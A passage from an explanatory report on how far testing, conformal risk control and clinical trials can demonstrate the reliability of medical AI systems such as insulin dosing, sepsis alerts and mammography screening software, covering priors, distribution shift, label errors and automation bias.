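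The extra demands are needed because weight can be moved around within each range. The flat prior spreads most of its weight over high failure rates, which a few tests rule out. The least favourable prior puts nearly all of its weight at a failure rate of about one in 4,200, because at a much higher rate the software would soon have failed, and at a much lower rate the claim would be true.

A single failure raises the requirement from 4,602 to 9,229 demands with the flat prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the least favourable one. It can also make the claim permanently impossible to support. In this example, that happens if the middle range extends above about one in 4,600. The least favourable prior places the best range at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure disproves. The assessor's stated beliefs then allow a rate at the top of the middle range, and no number of later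 successes can rule it out.

The factor of ten is not a general correction, because hardly anyone who commissions safety software would start from a flat prior, which gives a chance of only one in 10,000 that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But an assessor who picks a convenient prior may be relying on details that nobody has justified, and the comparison shows how much those details can affect the result. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that, for the strictest targets, the result will depend heavily on what the assessor can state beforehand. It is still unclear how best to obtain such statements from experts.

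### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far all assume that tests are independent, which is probably not true of the insulin software. Suppose the hospital treats 50 patients at a time and each receives four doses a day for five days, so that the 30,000 doses go to 1,500 patients. If fatal doses result from something about the patient, such as failing kidneys, one person's 20 doses amount to little more than one test. The hospital then has about 1,500 independent tests and can claim an upper limit of one in 500 patients.

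It can be hard to decide what counts as one test. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim level 3, which requires 30 million. But an operating system's response depends on what has happened since it started, so one test is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any run repeats. By the same reasoning, one test of a chatbot is a whole conversation. The calculation suits software that returns to the same state after each demand, as some nuclear protection systems do.

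Even a slight doubt about independence can change the result. Suppose the assessor who is 75 percent sure of the software moves 5 of the other 25 percentage points to a new possibility, that the software's failure rate is just above one in 10,000 but the tests are so alike that if it passes one it passes them all. Confidence now peaks at about 90 percent after 36,000 demands without a failure and never reaches 95. Further successes lower it to 85 percent after 100,000 demands and 43 percent after 300,000.

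The fall is reasonable because software that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about three times by then, so a perfect record starts to suggest a problem with the testing. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with several priors, and suggest that the tests may be too easy or that failures may be going unnoticed. The fall does not occur if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults at all, which is conceivable for a simple protection system but not for a learned model.

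### A system that changes after testing

An upper limit applies only to the version that passed the tests. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood points out that the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. He therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and starting the count again.

Salako and Muhammad cite a stricter rule from Littlewood and David Wright, who keep the earlier results, count the failure, and assume the repair had no effect. With the flat prior, this rule requires 9,229 demands in total. The failure must have occurred within the first 4,602, so at least 4,627 demands must come after the repair, slightly more than a fresh start would require.

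Retraining a learned model can change any of its outputs, so there is even less reason to apply the old version's record to the new one. If the supplier replaces the insulin model every 90 days, each version sets 18,000 doses, and evidence from use can never bring the upper limit on its failure rate below one in 6,000.

### Labels with more errors than the system

The tester also has to recognise every failure. Ladkin makes perfect detection a condition of the method, but in medicine the right answers come from people and definitions that are sometimes wrong. A real failure appears as a disagreement between the system and the label, unless the label is wrong too. It follows that

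true failure rate ≤ rate of disagreement + rate of wrong labels.

Suppose a system agrees with the label in all 30,000 cases, and one label in 1,000 is wrong. The upper limit on the system's failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 1,000, or 11 in 10,000. Testing more cases reduces only the first term, so the limit cannot fall below the label error rate of 1 in 1,000.

Label error rates in well-known test sets are far above one in 10,000. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 0.8 percent of the labels in the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, differ from the most common human vote. At that rate, a perfect system would appear to fail 240 times in 30,000 cases, although a target of one in 10,000 allows only three failures. *TamilEOT* (2026), on software that detects when a telephone caller has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1 percent of its test labels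 are correct, so a model that scored much higher would be matching wrong labels. The estimate is based on 197 clips judged by one listener, who was wrong about three of them.

Experts can re-examine the 240 apparent failures, but they also have to check cases where the system and the label agree, since both may be wrong. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of these cases is a failure, they would have to check 30,000 and find no failures. Li and colleagues have a similar problem when they replace some expert labels with those of an automatic judge. Their upper limit remains valid only if experts check a share of the judge's labels.

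For sepsis, the lowest error rate that can be measured is high, because two of the definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared disagree on at least 1.7 percent of encounters. Until doctors settle which definition is right, a claim that an alert errs in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 has no clear meaning.

### Claims that testing can support

All of these researchers see some value in measuring reliability. Littlewood argues that engineers can support moderate reliability claims for systems that act on demand, and his main example is the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. To show with 99 percent confidence that such a system fails on average no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure, or about 46,000 for once in 10,000. Engineers carried out a test on the larger scale after the station was licensed.

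The licence itself was based on weaker evidence. The earlier tests were intensive but did not represent real demands, so nobody could calculate a limit from them. Experts considered these tests alongside analysis of the code and the development process, and agreed that the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A review of the wider safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough.

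Ladkin and Littlewood set out the conditions for a valid calculation:

- The demands are independent, and the failure probability stays constant.
- The software starts each demand from a known state.
- The tests contain the same mix of cases as future use, which is often the hardest condition to guarantee.
- The testers detect every failure.
- Nothing outside the recorded inputs affects the result.

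The last condition can fail without anyone suspecting it. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The insulin software could come close to meeting these conditions for a moderate limit. The hospital would keep the software version unchanged, pick one dose at random for each patient and have specialists review it. With ten new patients a day, it would have 3,000 reviewed doses after 300 days. If the specialists found no dangerous doses and had missed none, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous doses would be one in 1,000.

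Some systems are much more reliable than anyone could have shown in advance. Littlewood mentions civil aircraft, whose service records have confirmed their engineers' claims, but also the Ariane 5 rocket, where equally competent engineers were wrong. When a reliability target is too strict to test, Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment. A hospital can sometimes relax the requirement on the model by adding a safeguard simple enough to check completely, such as a fixed cap on the insulin dose, although the benefit depends on how often the model and the safeguard would fail together.

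## Why a limit found in testing may not hold in use

The upper limit that a hospital obtains for its insulin software applies to the patients whose doses the specialists reviewed. It may not hold at another hospital, or at the same hospital five years later, because the cases in use may differ from the cases in the test. This difference is called distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

The mix of patients can change while the risk for each type of patient stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the insulin software errs mostly in patients with kidney failure, its overall rate of dangerous doses rises when the hospital opens a kidney unit and treats more of these patients.

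A disease can also become more or less common while sick patients look the same as before, which is called prevalence shift or label shift. Software that detects 90 percent of flu cases misses 10 cases per 10,000 patients when 1 percent of them have flu, and 100 when 10 percent do. If flu became that much more common in winter, a limit on missed cases per 10,000 patients would no longer hold, though a limit on the share of flu cases missed still would.

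In the third kind, often called concept shift, the link between the findings and the disease or its outcome changes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in patients with severe lung failure. The model, based on records from 2015 to 2020, gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. Some such patients can be treated with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. As ECMO improves, a new patient with the same findings may have a better chance than the patients in the old records had.

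A move to another hospital can bring all three changes at once, which is probably why Epic's sepsis model performed so differently at different sites. Separating them is still useful because an assessor can detect a change in the patients from their records alone, but can detect a changed link only by finding out what happened to the patients.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

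The approaches so far start with a threshold and then find its error rate. In *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), the user first chooses a tolerable error rate, then uses a set of labelled cases, called the calibration set, to determine the threshold.

Suppose a hospital wants its sepsis alert to miss at most 10 percent of septic patients. It has records of 19 past patients with confirmed sepsis, and the developer used none of these records for training.

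1. Run the model on all 19 patients and sort their scores. The three lowest are 12, 18 and 23.
2. For each possible threshold, count the patients whose scores fall below it, add one, and divide by 20.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is no more than 10 percent.

| Alert at this score or above | Patients missed | (Missed + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5% |
| 18 | 1 | 10% |
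| 23 | 2 | 15% |

The hospital sets the threshold at 18. The extra one in the count is for the next septic patient, who is counted as a miss because nobody knows their score yet.

This works because, if the next patient and the other 19 all come from the same source, the next patient is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order of scores. The alert misses this patient only if the score is one of the two lowest, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10 percent. Statisticians call the cases exchangeable when every order is equally likely. The argument holds even for a poor model, though such a model would have a low threshold and many false alarms.

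The same rule works for errors that vary in size if we add up the losses instead of counting misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the software left out. They used 1,000 images to set a threshold meant to keep the average loss within 10 percent, then checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average loss was 9.87 percent. That average could come from software that trims the edge of every polyp or from software that misses one polyp in ten completely.

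The loss must also never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Missed cases meet this condition, but total harm does not, because a lower threshold adds false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) calculates how much the guarantee weakens when this condition fails. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 100 candidate thresholds, the expected loss may exceed the chosen limit by up to 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, or up to 1.8 points with 10,000.

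### What the guarantee covers

The 10 percent is an average over all the random outcomes, including which 19 patients were in the calibration set. The hospital has only one such set, so the true miss rate at its threshold may be higher or lower. With 19 patients, there is a 42 percent chance that it is above 10 percent and an 8 percent chance that it is above 20 percent.

More calibration cases make any excess over the limit smaller, but hardly less likely. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) put the chance of exceeding a 10 percent limit at 48 percent with 500 calibration cases, though the excess would usually be less than two percentage points. A hospital that wants to be 90 percent sure that its own threshold keeps to the limit has to add a safety margin. By one formula they cite, it should allow a miss rate of only about 6.4 percent among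 the 500 cases. They also provide a larger margin for a hospital that keeps adding cases and resetting the threshold, since every reset is another opportunity to exceed the limit.

This weaker guarantee also explains why conformal risk control seems to need fewer cases than the 3/n rule. Even with no misses, its result cannot go below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 septic patients, compared with about 30,000 for a 95 percent upper confidence limit.

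The 10 percent miss rate is an average, so the rate can be much higher in one group of patients, and a miss may be almost certain for a patient with an unusual form of sepsis. The guarantee also assumes that the next patient is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier patients. This is no longer true at a new hospital, so the guarantee does not apply there.

### How far the error rate can rise

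There is still a limit on the damage, which depends on how different the two settings are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two settings give to any one event. If 3 percent of septic patients at one hospital are over 80 and have a normal temperature, and 8 percent are at another, the distance is at least 5 percentage points. A miss is also an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than the distance either. For any loss between 0 and 1,

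expected risk in use ≤ calibrated risk + total variation distance.

Here "risk" means average loss, as it does in statistics. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove the inequality for conformal thresholds in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. If the calibrated risk is 1 percent and the distance is 5 percent, the expected risk in use is at most 6 percent, or 600 errors in 10,000 cases where the hospital expected 100. The worst case occurs if the shift replaces 5 percent of the cases, all of which the system handled correctly, with cases that it always gets wrong.

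This problem is worst for strict limits. With a calibrated risk of one in 10,000, the same distance raises the bound to 501 errors in 10,000. Keeping the bound at two in 10,000 would require a distance of no more than one in 10,000, and it is hard to imagine two hospitals that similar.

The bound is often pessimistic because the distance counts every difference between the settings, including those that don't affect errors. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) compares the model's errors in the two settings instead of the raw records. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) generally gets tighter bounds with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only how often a score falls below each value. Some versions are much looser, such as the one in the original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which adds the distance once for each calibration case.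 With 500 cases and a distance of 5 percent, this adds 25 to the bound, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

A hospital can seldom calculate the distance, because it depends on how findings and outcomes occur together. Suppose two hospitals' patients have the same mix of findings and scores, but 2 in 100 patients without an alert have sepsis at one hospital and 7 in 100 at the other. Comparing the records would not reveal this difference until someone established which patients had sepsis. A hospital can therefore use unlabelled records to detect a large distance, but not to rule one out.

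An assessor with enough labelled cases from the new hospital could try to estimate the distance, but counting the system's errors on those cases would be easier and more direct. The bound is mainly useful for showing how small a shift can undo a strict limit.

### Reweighting the old cases

If only the mix of patients has changed, an assessor can correct for it by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the frequency of that patient's type in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one.

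Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 septic patients, of whom 100 are over 80. The alert misses 20 percent of the older patients and 5 percent of the younger ones, or 6.5 percent overall. At the new hospital, 40 percent of septic patients are over 80. Each older patient in the calibration set therefore gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each younger one a weight of 60/90, or two thirds. The weighted miss rate is 11 percent, so if the limit is 10 percent, the hospital has to lower the alert's threshold.

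The correction relies on three assumptions:

- A patient with given findings has the same chance of disease in both settings.
- Every type of patient in the new setting also occurs in the old one, since no weight can make up for a missing group.
- The weights are correct.

The first assumption is the hardest to defend. Older patients at the new hospital may take beta blockers, which slow the heart, more often than those in the test data, and the model has no record of their medicines. A normal pulse would then be less reassuring than it was in testing. If the alert misses 30 percent of the older patients instead of 20 percent, the true overall miss rate is 15 percent, while the weighted estimate is still 11 percent.

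Someone also has to estimate the weights, a problem that Angelopoulos and colleagues left for later research. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) finds that the error from estimated weights depends on the product of how wrong the weights are and how much the expected loss differs between types of patient, so wrong weights would cause no error if the alert missed the same share of patients of every type. Lou and Luo's bound also contains a term for a changed link between findings and outcome, which they show cannot be estimated without labels from the new setting.

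Unequal weights also reduce the amount of evidence. Lou and Luo measure this with the standard effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, this is 1,000² / 2,000, so the 1,000 patients provide no more evidence than 500 equally weighted ones. A large calibration set does not help an assessor who ignores the shift. In Lou and Luo's experiments, a method that ignored it broke its limit more often as the set grew, because the margin for chance shrank while the error from the shift remained.

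### Organ outlines in CT scans

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, tested whether such a limit holds on different patients. Their software marks organs in CT scans so that doctors can plan surgery or aim radiotherapy. They set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs so that the software would miss no more than 10 percent of the organ on average. They repeatedly divided 236 scans from AMOS, the collection on which they had trained the model. For each organ, the software stayed within the limit in at least 95 percent of the divisions, so the method worked where its assumption held.

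They then applied the same thresholds to RAOS, a collection of 163 scans from another source, including scans of 67 patients with cancer and 96 who had had an organ partly or completely removed. The missed share exceeded the limit for seven of the 12 organs. It rose from 6.3 to 29.7 percent for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and from 6.4 to 14.3 percent for the right kidney. Only the bladder, liver and stomach stayed within the limit with a useful threshold. The two adrenal glands also stayed within it, but with a threshold of zero, at which the software marks the entire scan as adrenal gland.

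Surgery does not appear to be the cause, since the average missed share was 11.1 percent in the cancer patients, 11.1 percent after partial removal and 12.2 percent after complete removal. Adhikary and colleagues could not identify the cause because the records did not describe the scanners or imaging protocols.

With only 59 calibration scans, the transfer looked better because typically two organs exceeded the limit instead of seven. The small sample required a wider safety margin, which lowered the thresholds and made the software mark more tissue, much of it wrongly. A reader who saw only the number of failures might conclude that the smaller sample had produced the safer system.

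The remedy was to reset the thresholds using labelled scans from the new collection. For six organs, 25 scans were enough to keep the missed share under 10 percent while at least half of what the software marked belonged to the organ. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands did not meet that standard even with 100 scans. These results used a stricter method that gives a high-probability guarantee. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 scans, but it limits the average missed share, which can conceal more bad cases. With 25 scans, it missed more than a tenth of an organ in up to 17.4 percent of patients, compared with at most 1 percent under the stricter method.

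These figures come from one model and one pair of collections, and the new thresholds were tested on scans from the same site that supplied the 25 labelled scans. Another hospital might need more. Still, many clinics could label 25 scans, particularly those that already outline organs by hand for radiotherapy.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also abstain, deciding only the cases where its score is clearly high or low and passing the rest to a person. If most of its errors are in the uncertain cases, abstaining avoids many of them and takes a modest amount of staff time.

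The error rate depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies conformal risk control to a language model that may decline to answer, and limits the chance that a question receives a wrong answer. If a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 1 percent by this count, but 10 percent of the answers a user reads are wrong.

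A more serious problem is that abstention depends on the system's own score, which can be wrong even when it indicates high confidence. In the beta blocker example, a septic patient with a steady pulse may get a very low score. The system then doesn't abstain, so the case never reaches the person who might have noticed that the patient was confused and cold. A shift can create such cases because the score measures how a patient compares with the training data, and an unfamiliar kind of patient won't necessarily get an uncertain score.

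Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, measured how many patients can be missed in this way. They used records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years, and models trained on another group in which deaths were more common. For each patient, the method tests two labels, death and survival, and keeps any that pass a threshold. If only survival remains, the system releases the patient without review. If only death remains, it flags the patient for urgent attention. If both or neither remain, it passes the case to a person.

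The researchers randomly divided the patients 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to adjust the scores to the new frequency of death, 31 to set a threshold for a 10 percent error rate, and the other 61 to check the result. The table shows the average results for a model based on clinical data.

| | Patients sent to review | Deaths among the unreviewed, as a share of all deaths | Patients whose true outcome was among the labels kept |
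|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting the scores | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| After adjusting the scores | 42.5% | 39.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | Not compared here |

After the adjustment, staff would have had less than half the work and the overall error rate would have been within its limit, but the system would have released 39 percent of the patients who went on to die. This was possible because only a minority of patients died. Among 1,000 such patients, about 228 die, and a 10 percent limit permits 100 errors. If all 100 errors are among those who die, the system can get 44 percent of the deaths wrong and still meet its guarantee.

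A separate threshold for the patients who died addresses this, but it needs enough deaths. A 10 percent limit requires at least nine deaths, since (0 + 1) / (9 + 1) is 10 percent, and a calibration set of 31 contained about seven on average. When there are too few, the method cannot rule out death for anyone, so nearly everyone goes back to review, which is safe but saves almost no work.

The study was retrospective, so no patients were sent home. It also left out patients whose two-year outcome was unknown, and the 200 divisions reuse the same 28 deaths, so the 39 percent is a rough figure. With or without adjusted scores, a second model, based on features of the scans, would have released about 41 percent of the patients who died. A correction designed for prevalence shift did worse with that model and would have released 84.5 percent of them. Such a correction requires that the patients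 who died looked alike in the two groups, which Li and colleagues do not assume.

A hospital that relies on abstention has to check some of the cases in which the system was confident. If doctors review 300 of these cases, chosen at random, and find no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate among confident cases. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would not provide this limit, no matter how many there were.

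### Forecasts that change the outcome

A shift can also come from the system itself, because doctors act on its forecasts and their treatment changes the outcomes. An error rate measured before release applies to patients whose doctors had not seen the forecasts.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has treated everyone, but the side effects are unpleasant and it wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with the better forecasts. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people whom it would have helped.

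This hypothetical example illustrates what happens to the model's measured accuracy. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
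| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A manager who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

A model can also appear less accurate in use because doctors act on its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure stays up, the warning counts as a false alarm. The model therefore looks worse as doctors prevent more of these falls, and the hospital may withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

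Whether a rise in AUROC is good or bad news depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Model directs treatment to | Previous practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
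| Patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without extreme conditions, but the simulations don't show how often it does. The setting is realistic in at least one respect, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

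Calibration gives a better signal than AUROC, but an ambiguous one. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survived, which would alert anyone who compared the two figures. But a mismatch also appears when treatment works better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their simple setting, that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after release only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A model meant to improve treatment decisions should therefore lose some calibration.

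Developers usually respond to lost calibration by retraining the model on recent patients, which can hide the harm. In the transplant example, the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model predicts 9 percent for the transplant patients, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the forecast falls to 0 percent and matches the records perfectly. Even a large improvement in the ECMO machine would go unnoticed, because the data no longer include any transplant patients who received ECMO.

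Mahrous and Di Pietro studied how much data a developer needs to keep a conformal guarantee valid when retraining a model until its forecasts and the resulting data settle down. The answer depends on *L*, the most the data can shift, in total variation, for each unit of change in the model. The required number of cases grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *L*)², which is 4 when *L* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the error rate in every such setting and still give informative predictions. A hospital would have trouble finding its own *L*, because it would have to observe how outcomes change under different models. The guarantee also covers only accuracy, so the forecast of 0 percent for transplant patients would satisfy it, because that forecast is accurate and has settled down.

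A better model for this purpose would predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, but it needs either data from randomised trials or records that contain every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. The second condition is hard to check, since a doctor's impression that a patient is frail may never be recorded. Comparing deaths before and after an existing model is introduced is an unreliable way to test it, because other things change in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour a trial that gives the forecasts to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others, then compares outcomes for the two groups' patients.

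## Trials in the place of use, with the people who use the system

A hospital eventually has to run a system on its own wards, with its own staff, to find out how it affects patients. It can do this in steps, so that most patients aren't exposed to the system until there is some evidence that it works. The developer starts with a retrospective test on stored records. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its outputs. In a supervised pilot, a few staff see the outputs and someone checks how they use them. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign the system to some patients or wards and compare the results. The times in the table are rough.

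| Step | Time and patients | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Weeks, if the records have labels; no patient affected | Errors on past cases, groups with poor results | Faults in live data, the response of staff |
| Silent trial | Months; no change in anyone's care | Late or missing data, number of alerts per shift | The response of staff |
| Supervised pilot | Weeks or months; dozens to hundreds of patients | Misread outputs, ignored alerts | Rare harms, whether patients do better than without the system |
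| Randomised trial | Years; hundreds to many thousands of patients | Changes in treatment or health, whatever their cause | Very rare harms, effects that appear later |

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials because they show how a model performs in conditions unlike those it was trained on, without affecting anyone's care. A month-long silent trial of the sepsis alert might reveal that blood results arrive two hours late at weekends, or that one ward would get 30 alerts a night. Doctors cannot act on forecasts they do not see, so the forecasts cannot change the outcomes used to judge them. But a hidden alert may correctly flag a patient whose sepsis the staff have missed, so the hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone watches the outputs and when that person must tell the staff.

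A pilot is the first chance to see people use the system, but it is small. If 300 patients go through it without serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 percent by the 3/n rule. Staff who know someone is watching may also check the outputs more carefully than they will a year later.

Randomised trials cost the most because differences in serious outcomes are small. Suppose an alert lowered the death rate among septic patients from 7.2 to 6.4 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from *p* to *q* at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

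7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

patients, which is 15,500 here. If 4.1 percent of encounters involve sepsis, as at Michigan, the trial would have to cover some 760,000 encounters. Researchers therefore often settle for an outcome that comes sooner. In one trial, four stroke centres switched at different times to software that finds blocked arteries on scans and alerts the team. Doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes earlier, but with 243 treated patients the trial was not designed to show whether anyone recovered better.

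Few manufacturers report trials of this kind. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024, 505 of which included a clinical study. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The other 259 summaries did not state the design, so the number of randomised trials may be higher than 12. Of the 903 devices, 97 percent had reached the market by a route that requires equivalence to an existing device but does not always require clinical testing.

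### A trial with 106,000 women

One of the largest trials of any medical AI took place in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software determined whether each examination needed one reader or two, and helped the readers find cancers.

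The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were missed at screening and others grew afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' performance, adds results from earlier reports on the same trial.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
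| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse than standard reading if the interval excluded an increase of 20 percent, which it narrowly did. They could not have derived this margin from data, because it is a judgement about tolerable risk.

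Part of the gain in sensitivity may reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. With AI, the readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Part of this gap may be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years. If the whole gap were overdiagnosis, sensitivity without those cases would be about 77 percent, and half of the gain would disappear. There is some evidence against overdiagnosis, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and include many that might never do so. The trial did not measure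 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Even a trial of 106,000 women leaves many risks without a useful upper limit. The trial does not exclude an 18 percent rise in interval cancers, which would mean about 320 more for every million women screened. If a dangerous fault never occurred among the 53,000 women in the AI group, the 3/n rule limits its rate to about one in 18,000, provided that someone would have noticed it. More likely than not, a fault that affects one woman in 100,000 would not have occurred in the trial.

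The risk to small groups of women is even harder to measure. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population contributed about 530 women to the AI arm, and we would expect only one interval cancer among them. If the software doubled that group's risk, the trial would hardly show it. The researchers also tested only one AI system in one country. Nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the publication of the main result, so a clinic that buys screening software today is likely to get a different version from the one tested.

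### Two error rates do not give a third

The Swedish researchers had to test readers and software together, because nobody could have worked out the result from separate tests of each. Suppose the reader accepts every correct prompt from the software. Then

cancers missed by both = cancers missed by the software × share of those that the reader also misses when the software shows nothing.

Testing the software alone gives the first factor. Neither that test nor a separate test of readers gives the second, because a reader's ordinary miss rate covers all cancers, including the easy ones, and is measured without the software.

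In an experiment described by Sánchez, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. At those rates, if the software missed ten cancers, the readers would miss 2.9 of them without AI and 6.1 with it. A safety estimate based on the readers' unaided skill would therefore understate the number of these missed cancers by about half. The experiment was small and deliberately included many software errors, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain.

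A system's effect on patients is easier to estimate when no specialist checks its results. One autonomous program for diabetic eye disease, tested prospectively on 900 people, had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent without a specialist checking its results on the spot. Those figures describe the accuracy of the results patients receive, although the benefit still depends on whether patients then see an eye doctor.

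### Following wrong advice

People also accept wrong suggestions that they could have corrected. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had in fact written the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

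Products on sale are unlikely to be wrong in 30 percent of cases, but a lower error rate would mainly make the problem harder to see. If 2 percent of suggestions were wrong and the inexperienced readers reacted to them the same way, they would still get four out of five of those cases wrong, but their overall accuracy would drop by only 1.2 percentage points.

Training is the obvious remedy, but there is little evidence on whether it works. In another trial, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with access to a language model's suggestions. For about half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it included no untrained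 doctors for comparison.

When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, it reduced their accuracy by about as much whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with software may therefore not be adding a new kind of error, although one program can give the same bad advice in every clinic that uses it.

### Ignoring good advice

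During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around suspicious tissue on the video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 percent of examinations with the software and 36.7 percent without it.

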